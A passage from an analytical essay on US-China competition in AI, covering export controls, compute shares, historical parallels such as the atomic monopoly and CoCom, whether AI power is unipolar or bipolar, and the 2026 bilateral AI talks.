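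Selling chips carries the opposite risk. If China caught up quickly as a result, the United States would become the state that feared decline. Export controls can change which government is more afraid, but they can't reassure both at once. An agreement that both governments could verify might do that.

Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about such an agreement. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it counts either outcome as the worst possible, it will build. But if inspections could cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back. They describe the contest as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other. They give each side a score of 10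 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a one in nine chance that the other will. But this result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman put the value of winning so low because they think the winner would probably face a war, lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to whoever controlled the AI. Someone who expects the United States to avoid those dangers would put the value much higher, and Amodei seems closer to that view. Export controls may also lead American leaders to value winning more highly, because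 they make winning alone look more achievable.

Some other proposals don't require either side to trust the other. RAND's researchers suggest spreading data centres out and protecting them better, so that no single attack could stop a country's AI programme. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, would prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over winning the race to it. They don't try to restrict the pace of progress or promise the United States a lead. Making data centres harder to attack works against MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. If a state can always sabotage its rival, it has less to fear from falling behind, but it may be tempted to strike in a crisis. If it can't, it has nothing to gain by striking early, though it may feel more helpless as the gap grows. RAND's approach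 looks safer while the gap is small, and the case for MAIM gets stronger if one country is about to pull far ahead.

Rendall and colleagues make a smaller suggestion that would help under either approach. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could likewise publish its research on keeping AI under control. China would gain little military power from this research, and the United States would be less likely to suffer from an AI accident in China. However, some methods of controlling a model also make it more useful, so American officials would have to decide which ones were safe to share.

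## What did earlier technological monopolies bring their owners?

Amodei wants the United States and its allies to have sole possession of the most capable AI, a position no country has yet held for long. The nearest precedents are the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, Britain's industrial lead in the nineteenth century, and the Western embargo on advanced technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The countries holding these advantages gained something from each, though usually less than they had hoped.

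### The atomic monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. American forecasts of how long this would last varied widely. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, told the secretary of war that another country could catch up in three or four years. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. By the CIA's own account, its analysts estimated in July 1948 that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably in mid-1953, and they repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, attributes the error to tight Soviet security and to analysts so absorbed in Soviet intentions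 that they neglected the nuclear programme.

Groves was confident partly because he thought he controlled the raw material. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint agency to buy up the world's uranium, and by the end of 1945 it controlled nearly all current output, most of it from the Belgian Congo. This was the period's closest parallel to controlling chips, and it failed quickly. Soviet teams searching occupied Germany found about 100 tonnes of uranium. One Soviet physicist later said this had saved a year. Moscow then developed mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Advanced chips should be harder to replace, because a country has to learn how to make them, while it can find uranium by prospecting.

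Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, dates the start of the Soviet crash programme to 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who spied for the Soviet Union, described the American plutonium bomb in detail in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. Holloway has estimated elsewhere that without espionage the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, which suggests spying shortened the American monopoly by about two years or more.

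The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, including uranium mining. It would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The Americans would destroy their bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. In December the commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and Soviet opposition later blocked it in the Security Council.

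Stalin might have refused any plan, since he was already ten months into his own project and did not want foreign inspectors travelling around the Soviet Union. But Baruch's terms gave him little reason to reconsider, because he would have had to stop work and open his country while the Americans still had bombs. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI would require similar trust from China, and it includes no date or condition for the leading side to give up its lead.

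### What the bomb did for American diplomacy

American leaders hoped the bomb would make Stalin easier to deal with, but at the first postwar meeting of foreign ministers, in London in September 1945, it made him harder to deal with. Holloway explains that Stalin adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" because he thought concessions would invite more pressure. Over the next three years he tightened communist control of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin.

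The bomb was also less of a threat than it looked. According to the historian David Rosenberg, the United States had 50 atomic bombs in July 1948, none of them assembled, and 39 men needed about two days to put one together. The B-29 bombers that Truman sent to Europe during the blockade could not carry atomic bombs. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan the Joint Chiefs approved that December assumed that the Soviet army would overrun most of Western Europe anyway and the Allies would have to fight their way back much as they had in 1944.

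But Stalin took care not to start a war. His forces did not shoot down the planes supplying West Berlin, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted. In Holloway's view, the bomb made him more cautious and less willing to compromise, which left relations worse than they would otherwise have been. The bomb also gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. That promise has lasted far longer than the monopoly and was probably the monopoly's most valuable result.

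In *Tempting Fate*, Avey (2019) asks why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. He argues that their leaders don't expect a nuclear attack because it would also damage the attacker's own interests, so a weaker state can safely fight for limited aims. In October 1973, for example, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and at first dug in close to it instead of advancing towards Israel. Other states look for a protector. Holloway describes how Chinese leaders who wanted to enter the Korean War in 1950 argued that their alliance with the Soviet Union would deter an American atomic attack.

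In his War on the Rocks review, *Lessons from Conflicts Between Nuclear and Non-Nuclear States*, Alexander Lanoszka draws out the odd implication that a weaker state has less reason to fear nuclear weapons when its opponent's conventional forces are so strong that it would not need them. A state with a large army has to be more careful, because it might frighten the nuclear power into using them. This fits the Soviet Union of 1946 to 1948, which had the largest army in Europe and is the only one of Avey's four cases that never led to war.

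An AI lead would probably leave a rival fewer openings of this kind. The atomic bomb was useful for little except destroying cities and large bases, and by 1953 Eisenhower complained that a "tabu" surrounded even that. A government could use AI in a dispute of almost any size, for example to plan a blockade or break into an army's supply system, and no comparable taboo would stop it. So an AI lead might bring more influence in everyday disputes than the atomic monopoly did, which would also give rivals more reasons to resist.

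### Why Washington did not attack first

The military historian Gian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war was widespread in the United States after 1945, although leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. Groves, however, wrote bluntly in January 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy the ability of any country outside its firm alliances to make atomic weapons. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested going to war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech, and the air force soon suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

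Marc Trachtenberg's "A Wasting Asset" (1988), the best-known study of the debate, shows that officials took the argument for preventive war more seriously than historians had assumed, and kept discussing it for years after the monopoly ended. *America's Cold Warrior* describes the origins of NSC-68, a strategy paper that a State Department team under Paul Nitze drafted in early 1950. NSC-68 warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years, but it rejected preventive war because many Americans would find it repugnant and because an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. In a 1953 memorandum, Eisenhower asked whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, and the next year a Pentagon study group suggested provoking one. His administration formally ruled out preventive war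 in December 1954.

Truman had chosen to build a more powerful weapon instead. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, "a scant nine months" later according to a CIA history quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Holloway classes that weapon as an intermediate type and dates the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb to November 1955, which would still limit the second American lead to three years.

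Military weakness did as much as moral scruple to prevent an American attack on the Soviet Union. In 1949 a first strike would have killed enormous numbers of people and still left the Soviet army able to take most of Western Europe. A country that led in AI might be able to sabotage a rival's project without killing anybody, at least at first. It would have less reason to hold back than Truman did, so his restraint is only slightly reassuring.

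### Britain's head start

Britain led the world in industry from about the 1780s to the 1880s. Around 1860, with about 2 per cent of the world's population, it produced roughly half of the world's iron and coal. For much of the century of its lead, it tried to keep its technology at home. Parliament prohibited skilled workers from emigrating and in 1774 began to ban exports of textile machinery. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States, reportedly disguised as a farm labourer. By the end of 1790 he was running a mill in Rhode Island with machines he had rebuilt from memory. The historian David Jeremy found that the British laws did little to stop the flow of people and machines. Parliament dropped the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843, partly because British machine makers wanted foreign customers, which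 is much the same case that Nvidia makes for selling chips to China.

The lead gave Britain great influence over countries its ships could reach. Steamships helped a small British force defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports and destroyed slave ships, and within months Brazil passed a law against the trade. Britain had much less influence on the European continent. In 1863 its prime minister, Lord Palmerston, hinted that anyone who attacked Denmark would have to fight others as well. Prussia and Austria invaded in 1864, and Britain stayed out because its army was too small to matter. It also stood by in 1866 and 1870, while Prussia defeated Austria and then France and created the German state that later became Britain's main rival.

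An innovation could even reduce the leader's advantage. HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, outclassed every other battleship, including Britain's own large fleet of older ones. Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909, and the two navies then raced from a more equal start. When DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shareholders similarly feared that a cheaper method would make the American stock of chips less valuable.

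### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) offers an explanation of why early leads in a technology often bring little advantage. According to a review for the IMF (2024), he opposes the leading-sectors theory, in which the country that first masters the key new industries becomes the dominant economy. Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, makes a country richer mainly by spreading through all of its industries. How fast it spreads depends largely on how many engineers the country trains to use it, and less on its best scientists.

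In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and their productivity rose faster in the 1990s. Britain's own lead owed much to mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures to working people. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was trying to explain only how technology made Britain the economic leader, not the whole of its rise. His theory therefore concerns wealth and productivity, and does not directly predict who would win a war.

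In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), Drezner, Wei and colleagues discuss Ding's book with him. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, objects that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, so Ding's theory is better at explaining the past than at guiding policy. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States partly because it had far fewer people, but even more because it grew complacent and put off economic reform. China has four times the American population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the size of the American one, with 85 per cent of the output per person, while China's economy is now at about 65 per cent. Japan was therefore a serious challenger, although the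 unusually strong yen of those years inflated its figures. The comparison does not show that slow diffusion did more to stop Japan than population or complacency did.

If Ding is right, a monopoly on the best models would bring the United States little unless its companies and armed forces used them widely. A country whose models were a year behind could gain more by spreading them faster. Ding expects the United States to do better than China at this too, because American computer scientists work in a wider range of industries. He therefore thinks the United States could stay ahead without a monopoly.

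But diffusion also requires chips, because every company that uses a model needs computing power to run it. In January 2025 Amodei wanted to ban sales of the H20, which he described as less efficient for training and more efficient for producing a model's answers. A shortage of such chips would limit how widely Chinese companies could use a model, even one they had copied or been given. Ding's theory therefore supports export controls more than Ding himself does.

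### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The closest precedent for those controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies founded in 1949 and closed in 1994. Its members, eventually most of NATO plus Japan and Australia, agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear materials and militarily useful goods that they would not sell to communist countries unless every member consented. No treaty required them to comply.

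Scholars disagree about how much the embargo achieved. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), concluded that the broad early controls did little to weaken Soviet military power and pushed Eastern Europe into closer trade with Moscow. The later controls on computers probably did more. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360, first delivered in 1965, and its first versions appeared in the early 1970s. Chris Miller, in *Chip War* (2022), argues that copying kept the Soviet chip industry behind, because by the time it had reproduced an American chip, the Americans had newer ones. In a 1985 paper, the US government estimated that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had fallen from 10 to 12 years to 4 to 6 years, and attributed this to stolen and illegally bought technology. The government wanted stricter controls, so it had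 a reason to stress theft.

Much of the lag would probably have existed without CoCom, because Soviet industry also fell behind in areas where the West was willing to sell. In 1966 Fiat agreed to help build a huge car factory in the Soviet Union, and the company that ran it was still making cars based on a 1960s Fiat more than forty years later. Soviet managers had little reason to improve a product that customers would queue for anyway. Chinese technology companies compete fiercely with each other, so an equally strict embargo might slow them less.

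The embargo caused quarrels among the allies. In 1957 Britain abandoned the extra restrictions that applied only to China. In 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline, and several European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, told the companies to honour their contracts. Reagan gave way within five months. In 1987 it became public that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. The same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that export controls had cost the American economy about $9 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) argues that CoCom worked best when the United States led by example and kept its demands limited. The chip controls likewise depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation,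 but there is no body like CoCom in which those governments have an equal vote.

CoCom's political effect took decades to appear. In 1984 Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, warned publicly that computerised Western weapons were changing warfare. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that being cut off from Western technology and production raised the cost of the Cold War for Moscow and helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to end it. This is the best historical support for the "eternal 1991" that Amodei hoped for. But the Soviet economy also had other deep problems, and the embargo had by then lasted about forty years, while Amodei expects the critical period for AI to last only until 2030.

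### What a self-improving lead would change

An atomic bomb cannot help design a better one, but AI may be able to. Soviet physicists were copying a fixed design, and once they had built it they had the kind of bomb the Americans had used against Nagasaki. If AI speeds up its own development, a one-year lead may matter more over time, even if it stays one year long. If a model's abilities could be measured on a single scale and doubled every year, a one-year lead would make the leader's models twice as capable as its rival's. If they doubled every three months, the same lead would make them sixteen times as capable.

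Britain's industrial lead is the closest precedent for a technology that helps improve itself, because British engineers used machine tools to build better machine tools. The lead lasted a century, but the improvements came slowly enough for other countries to hire British engineers and buy British machines. AI might leave other countries less time to catch up. Etel Solingen, a political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and Xinyue Wei also ask whether AI is a special case because it can replace workers and drive its own spread. Ding attributes slow diffusion to the need to train enough engineers. If AI could do much of the engineers' work, that part of the delay would shrink.

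Stealing an AI model would also have a different effect from stealing a bomb design. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb in 1945, but the country did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, because it first had to build reactors and chemical plants. A stolen AI model would be a finished product, and could start work on its own successor as soon as the thief had enough chips to run it. So the Soviet case supports both of Amodei's policies, protecting the models and restricting the chips. It also suggests that after a theft, the supply of chips would largely determine how much of the lead was left.

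## Is AI power today unipolar, bipolar or spread wider?

Amodei expected a bipolar world if China had millions of chips in 2026 or 2027, and a unipolar one if it did not. By December 2026 neither description fitted well. Including smuggled chips, China had the computing power of perhaps two million advanced chips at the end of 2025, but American companies had several times more, which is too large a gap for his bipolar world. Chinese models were still only months behind the best American ones, which is too close for his unipolar world. The powerful AI he forecast has not clearly arrived either, although his forecast runs to the end of 2027.

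### Who has the chips

Analysts usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would give the same processing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, used customs records to estimate where the chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

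The American share was 60 to 63 per cent each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *Chart of the Week*, a summary of the Epoch data by the investment newsletter Banyan Hill. China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many of them were weaker models.

Other estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, while five American companies owned more than 70 per cent and Google alone owned about 25 per cent. That count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then, with a median of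 660,000. Adding the median to 5 per cent of Stanford's total gives China about 9 per cent. Epoch AI also says the median would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a share closer to 12 per cent.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures the same ownership data in gigawatts of electricity and puts China's share at about 11 per cent instead of 5. Older and Chinese-made chips need more power to do the same work, so they count for more in this measure. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* estimates that in May 2025 China had 15 per cent of the performance of the world's chip clusters and the United States had about 75 per cent. Researchers can only count the clusters they know about, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

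### What the controls let through

Washington has loosened and tightened its controls several times since the start of 2025:

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | published caps on chip exports to most countries |
| April 2025 | blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China |
| May 2025 | said it would not enforce the January caps |
| July 2025 | allowed H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | agreed to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200, for a 25 per cent fee |
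| January 2026 | began to judge H200 licences case by case instead of presuming a refusal |
| November 2026 | extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The H200 decision could have changed the balance of compute. Documents released with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show that companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so those approvals alone could have added over 40 per cent to China's two million.

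Very few of the chips seem to have arrived. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. In May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but had received none. In July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them. Beijing was probably part of the reason so few arrived, as it at first held H200s up at customs.

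Renting chips abroad has mattered more. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips in foreign data centres made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they are better suited to training the best models, and ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use for that purpose. This equals about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

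The November rule is meant to close this route. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of processing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 760 H100s. If a data centre starts renting to such a company later, its operator needs a licence then. The rule also formally withdraws the January 2025 caps.

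ChinaTalk calculates that each 10 per cent of China's rented compute that the rule stops will delay China's access to frontier-scale compute by a little more than a month by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require stopping about half of it. Whether the rule can stop that much depends on enforcement, which ChinaTalk doubts, and on an exemption for systems that recommend content to users. One of Malaysia's biggest data-centre landlords gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which could describe much of its computing as recommendation.

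Chinese production is far too small to replace these imports. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of AI compute to fall from under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of new computing power in China, largely because Nvidia's official sales there had stopped.

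China has plenty of electricity but not enough chips to use it, on the figures in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, although some commentators think electricity will matter more than chips. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. But Heffernan estimates that all the Huawei chips made since the start of that year could use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

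### How far behind are Chinese models?

China trails the United States by much less in models than in chips. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate of about 6.5 months from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Both figures are close to Amodei's six to twelve months and consistent with Anthropic's "at least several months", although Anthropic lobbies for tighter controls and so has an interest in presenting the lead as valuable and fragile.

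Some measures show hardly any gap between the best American and Chinese models. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, the top American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

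Government testers have found larger differences on harder work. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20 per cent more software-engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. A joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, found it well behind the latest American models in cyber capabilities, Heffernan reports. Most people who compare chatbots on Arena don't test their hacking skills, so a model can do very well there and still be much less useful to an army.

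The figures also differ because most of them compare models that anyone can use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, only to selected partners. A comparison of public models would have left it out and made the American lead look smaller. Chinese companies may be holding back models too, and Anthropic says they increasingly keep their best ones proprietary.

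A lag in months also depends on how fast AI is improving. The Institute for Progress calculated that the American advantage in training compute, about 16-fold, should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. Closing a 16-fold gap takes 13 months if effective compute, which combines chips and better methods, grows about thirteenfold a year. If it grew thirteenfold every six months, closing the same gap would take only six or seven months.

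By this estimate, even if American companies stopped distillation completely, their lead would be about 13 months, near the bottom of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. To extend it much further, the United States would also have to widen the gap in compute, which is why the rule on rented chips matters to Anthropic's plan.

### One pole or two?

Thompson's thresholds are for states' overall power, but we can try them on AI. AI power would be unipolar if one state held more than half of it, and bipolar if two states each held at least a quarter. Lind puts the GDP of past great powers at 17 to 45 per cent of the leading state's, which gives us a second test.

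Segal's figures include a count of notable models, which is a rough measure of model-building. In 2024 American organisations produced 40, Chinese organisations 15 and European organisations 3. Of these 58 models, 69 per cent were American and 26 per cent Chinese.

| Measure | United States | China | China relative to the US | Thompson's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute supplied since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 14% | unipolar |
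| Known chip clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 20% | unipolar |
| Notable models, 2024 | 69% | 26% | 38% | unipolar and bipolar |

Measured by compute, the world is clearly unipolar on Thompson's test, and China is around the bottom of the range on Lind's. Measured by number of models, the world meets Thompson's conditions for both unipolarity and bipolarity. The bipolar result is fragile, because three more models from other countries would push China's share below 25 per cent.

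A count of models doesn't measure their quality, and capability is harder to divide into shares. Arena scores don't give meaningful percentages because the scale has no natural zero. China's best score was 97 per cent of the American one, which makes the two countries look almost equal. If every score were 1,000 points lower, the same two models would have scored 503 and 464, and China would have had 92 per cent.

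It makes more sense to count the countries whose best model is within a set time of the frontier. China lags by about 6.5 months, so there is one AI power if the limit is three months and two if it is a year. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) in effect uses the longer limit when it calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". So does Segal, who calls the AI world bipolar while giving the United States five times China's share of cluster performance.

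Which measure of AI power matters depends on how the AI is used. If American and Chinese models needed the same computing power to run, the United States could run about seven times as many copies at once, which would help it put AI to work throughout its economy and armed forces. But a country might need only a good model and a modest number of chips to find a flaw in one important network. China can therefore be close to the United States in some dangerous capabilities but far behind in the scale at which it can use them.

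The United States has had most of the world's AI compute throughout, yet its lead in models has stayed at a matter of months. This weakens a step in Amodei's argument, that a shortage of chips would leave only the United States and its allies with powerful models. The shortage may still matter more as training costs rise, but so far the US share of chips has not produced a unipolar distribution of models.

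### Will AI spread beyond two countries?

No third country is close at the moment. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. Segal mentions the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to lead in some part of the industry. *Compute Forecast* projects that China will have around 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2031, Europe about 5 per cent and all other countries except the United States about 11 per cent. That leaves the United States with 69 per cent, still well over Thompson's threshold.

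Many foreign-policy experts nevertheless expect AI to spread. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and those of partner institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, although only 237 people answered every section. Respondents placed the world of 2035 on a scale from 0, where two or three actors can build frontier AI, to 100, where dozens can. Forty-six per cent expected concentration and 54 per cent expected diffusion. Most held strong views, with only 10 per cent choosing a score between 40 and 60.

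The overall majority expecting diffusion comes from the oldest respondents. Only 32 per cent of the 95 people aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with about 57 per cent of those aged 35 to 64 (61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49 and 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64). Of the respondents who gave their location, 84 per cent were based in North America and only 3 per cent in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey shows very little about what Chinese experts expect. CFR also did not draw a representative sample of experts from any region.

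An "actor" in the survey could also be a company. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were the only frontier developers in 2035, AI would be concentrated in three actors but one country. A forecast of two or three actors could therefore fit either of Amodei's worlds.

RAND's 2025 report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* describes eight possible futures and emphasises how centralised AGI development is. The one closest to Amodei's "eternal 1991" is "The New '90s", named after the decade in which the United States had no rival. In others, American adversaries gain power. The scenarios don't show which future is likely, but they cover more outcomes than the two in the essay.

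### The argument over the world's poles

Scholars disagree about overall polarity, as they can about AI, largely because different measures produce different results. In their 2023 Foreign Affairs article "The Myth of Multipolarity", Brooks and Wohlforth wrote that the world was still unipolar, though less fully than in the 1990s. They noted that American companies earned 53 per cent of profits in high-technology industries and Chinese companies 6 per cent. They prefer profits to GDP because most of the money from a phone assembled in China may go to an American company.

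Lind compares whole economies instead, and by that measure China is much closer to the United States than the Soviet Union ever was. In 2026 Randall Schweller described the present system as "unbalanced bipolarity", with two poles, one stronger than the other. This fits Lind's count of two poles and much of what Brooks and Wohlforth say about the American lead.

Few of these writers think the world is multipolar. C. Raja Mohan, an Indian scholar of foreign policy, argued in "The Multipolar Delusion" (2026) that governments talking about a multipolar world underestimate how far American power still exceeds that of other states. His argument fits the AI figures well, since India, Europe and Japan have large economies but play almost no part in training frontier models.

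Yan Xuetong, a political scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had already described a bipolar rivalry between the United States and China in 2020. He thought it would centre on digital technology more than on ideology, and that nuclear weapons would prevent a major war, leaving an "uneasy peace". In his account, the two powers compete for a lead in technology, so neither can treat chip controls as an ordinary trade dispute.

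If Lind, Schweller or Yan is right, the United States has a large lead in AI compute over China, which is already a pole despite having less. Wohlforth's argument that one dominant power brings peace doesn't cover this case, because it required that power to lead in nearly everything. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, the United States is already dominant and its advantages in chips reinforce that, so Amodei's unipolar world would mostly extend the present one.

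### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both promised another exchange by the end of November.

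Before that exchange, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said its aims included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good practice for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to make sure AI "remains under human control".

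The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's version is vaguer than Bessent's and does not mention weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The 2026 understanding covers many more kinds of military action but is less firm. An incident channel would be more useful than a general promise because it could help the two governments tell an AI accident from an attack, provided officials use it in a crisis.

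The Shenzhen meeting took place on the day the American rule on rented chips took effect, and Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. China came to the talks anyway. Ding had feared that tighter controls would make cooperation on safety harder. So far they have not prevented it, although it has produced little. Anthropic argues that such talks have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead. These talks began when American models were several months ahead and the two governments were still disagreeing about chips.

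## Would advanced AI change how one-power and two-power systems work?

Washington and Beijing hold talks because neither can tell the other what to do. Waltz and Wohlforth disagree about how weaker states treat the strongest one, but both assume that weaker states also keep their own armies and make their own decisions. If advanced AI took away that independence, the record of past great powers would be a poor guide to what came next.

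### Leading or ruling

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could stop any threat to its supremacy and would control matters such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be an elected world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. The United States of the 1990s was far from being a singleton. It could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, and it had no power to tax them.

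A singleton would be stable in two of the three senses almost by definition, because there would be no other great power to fight it or replace it. Wars between states would disappear too, but partly because any fighting would count as rebellion. Qin had no rivals left in its own region after 221 BC, but rebels destroyed its dynasty about fifteen years later. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other technologies might let a singleton prevent such challenges for ever. He saw benefits in this, such as an end to arms races, but also a danger that a bad singleton would lack the corrections that states face today. If a state adopts a ruinous economic system now, its people can leave or see that life is better elsewhere, and other states can overtake it.

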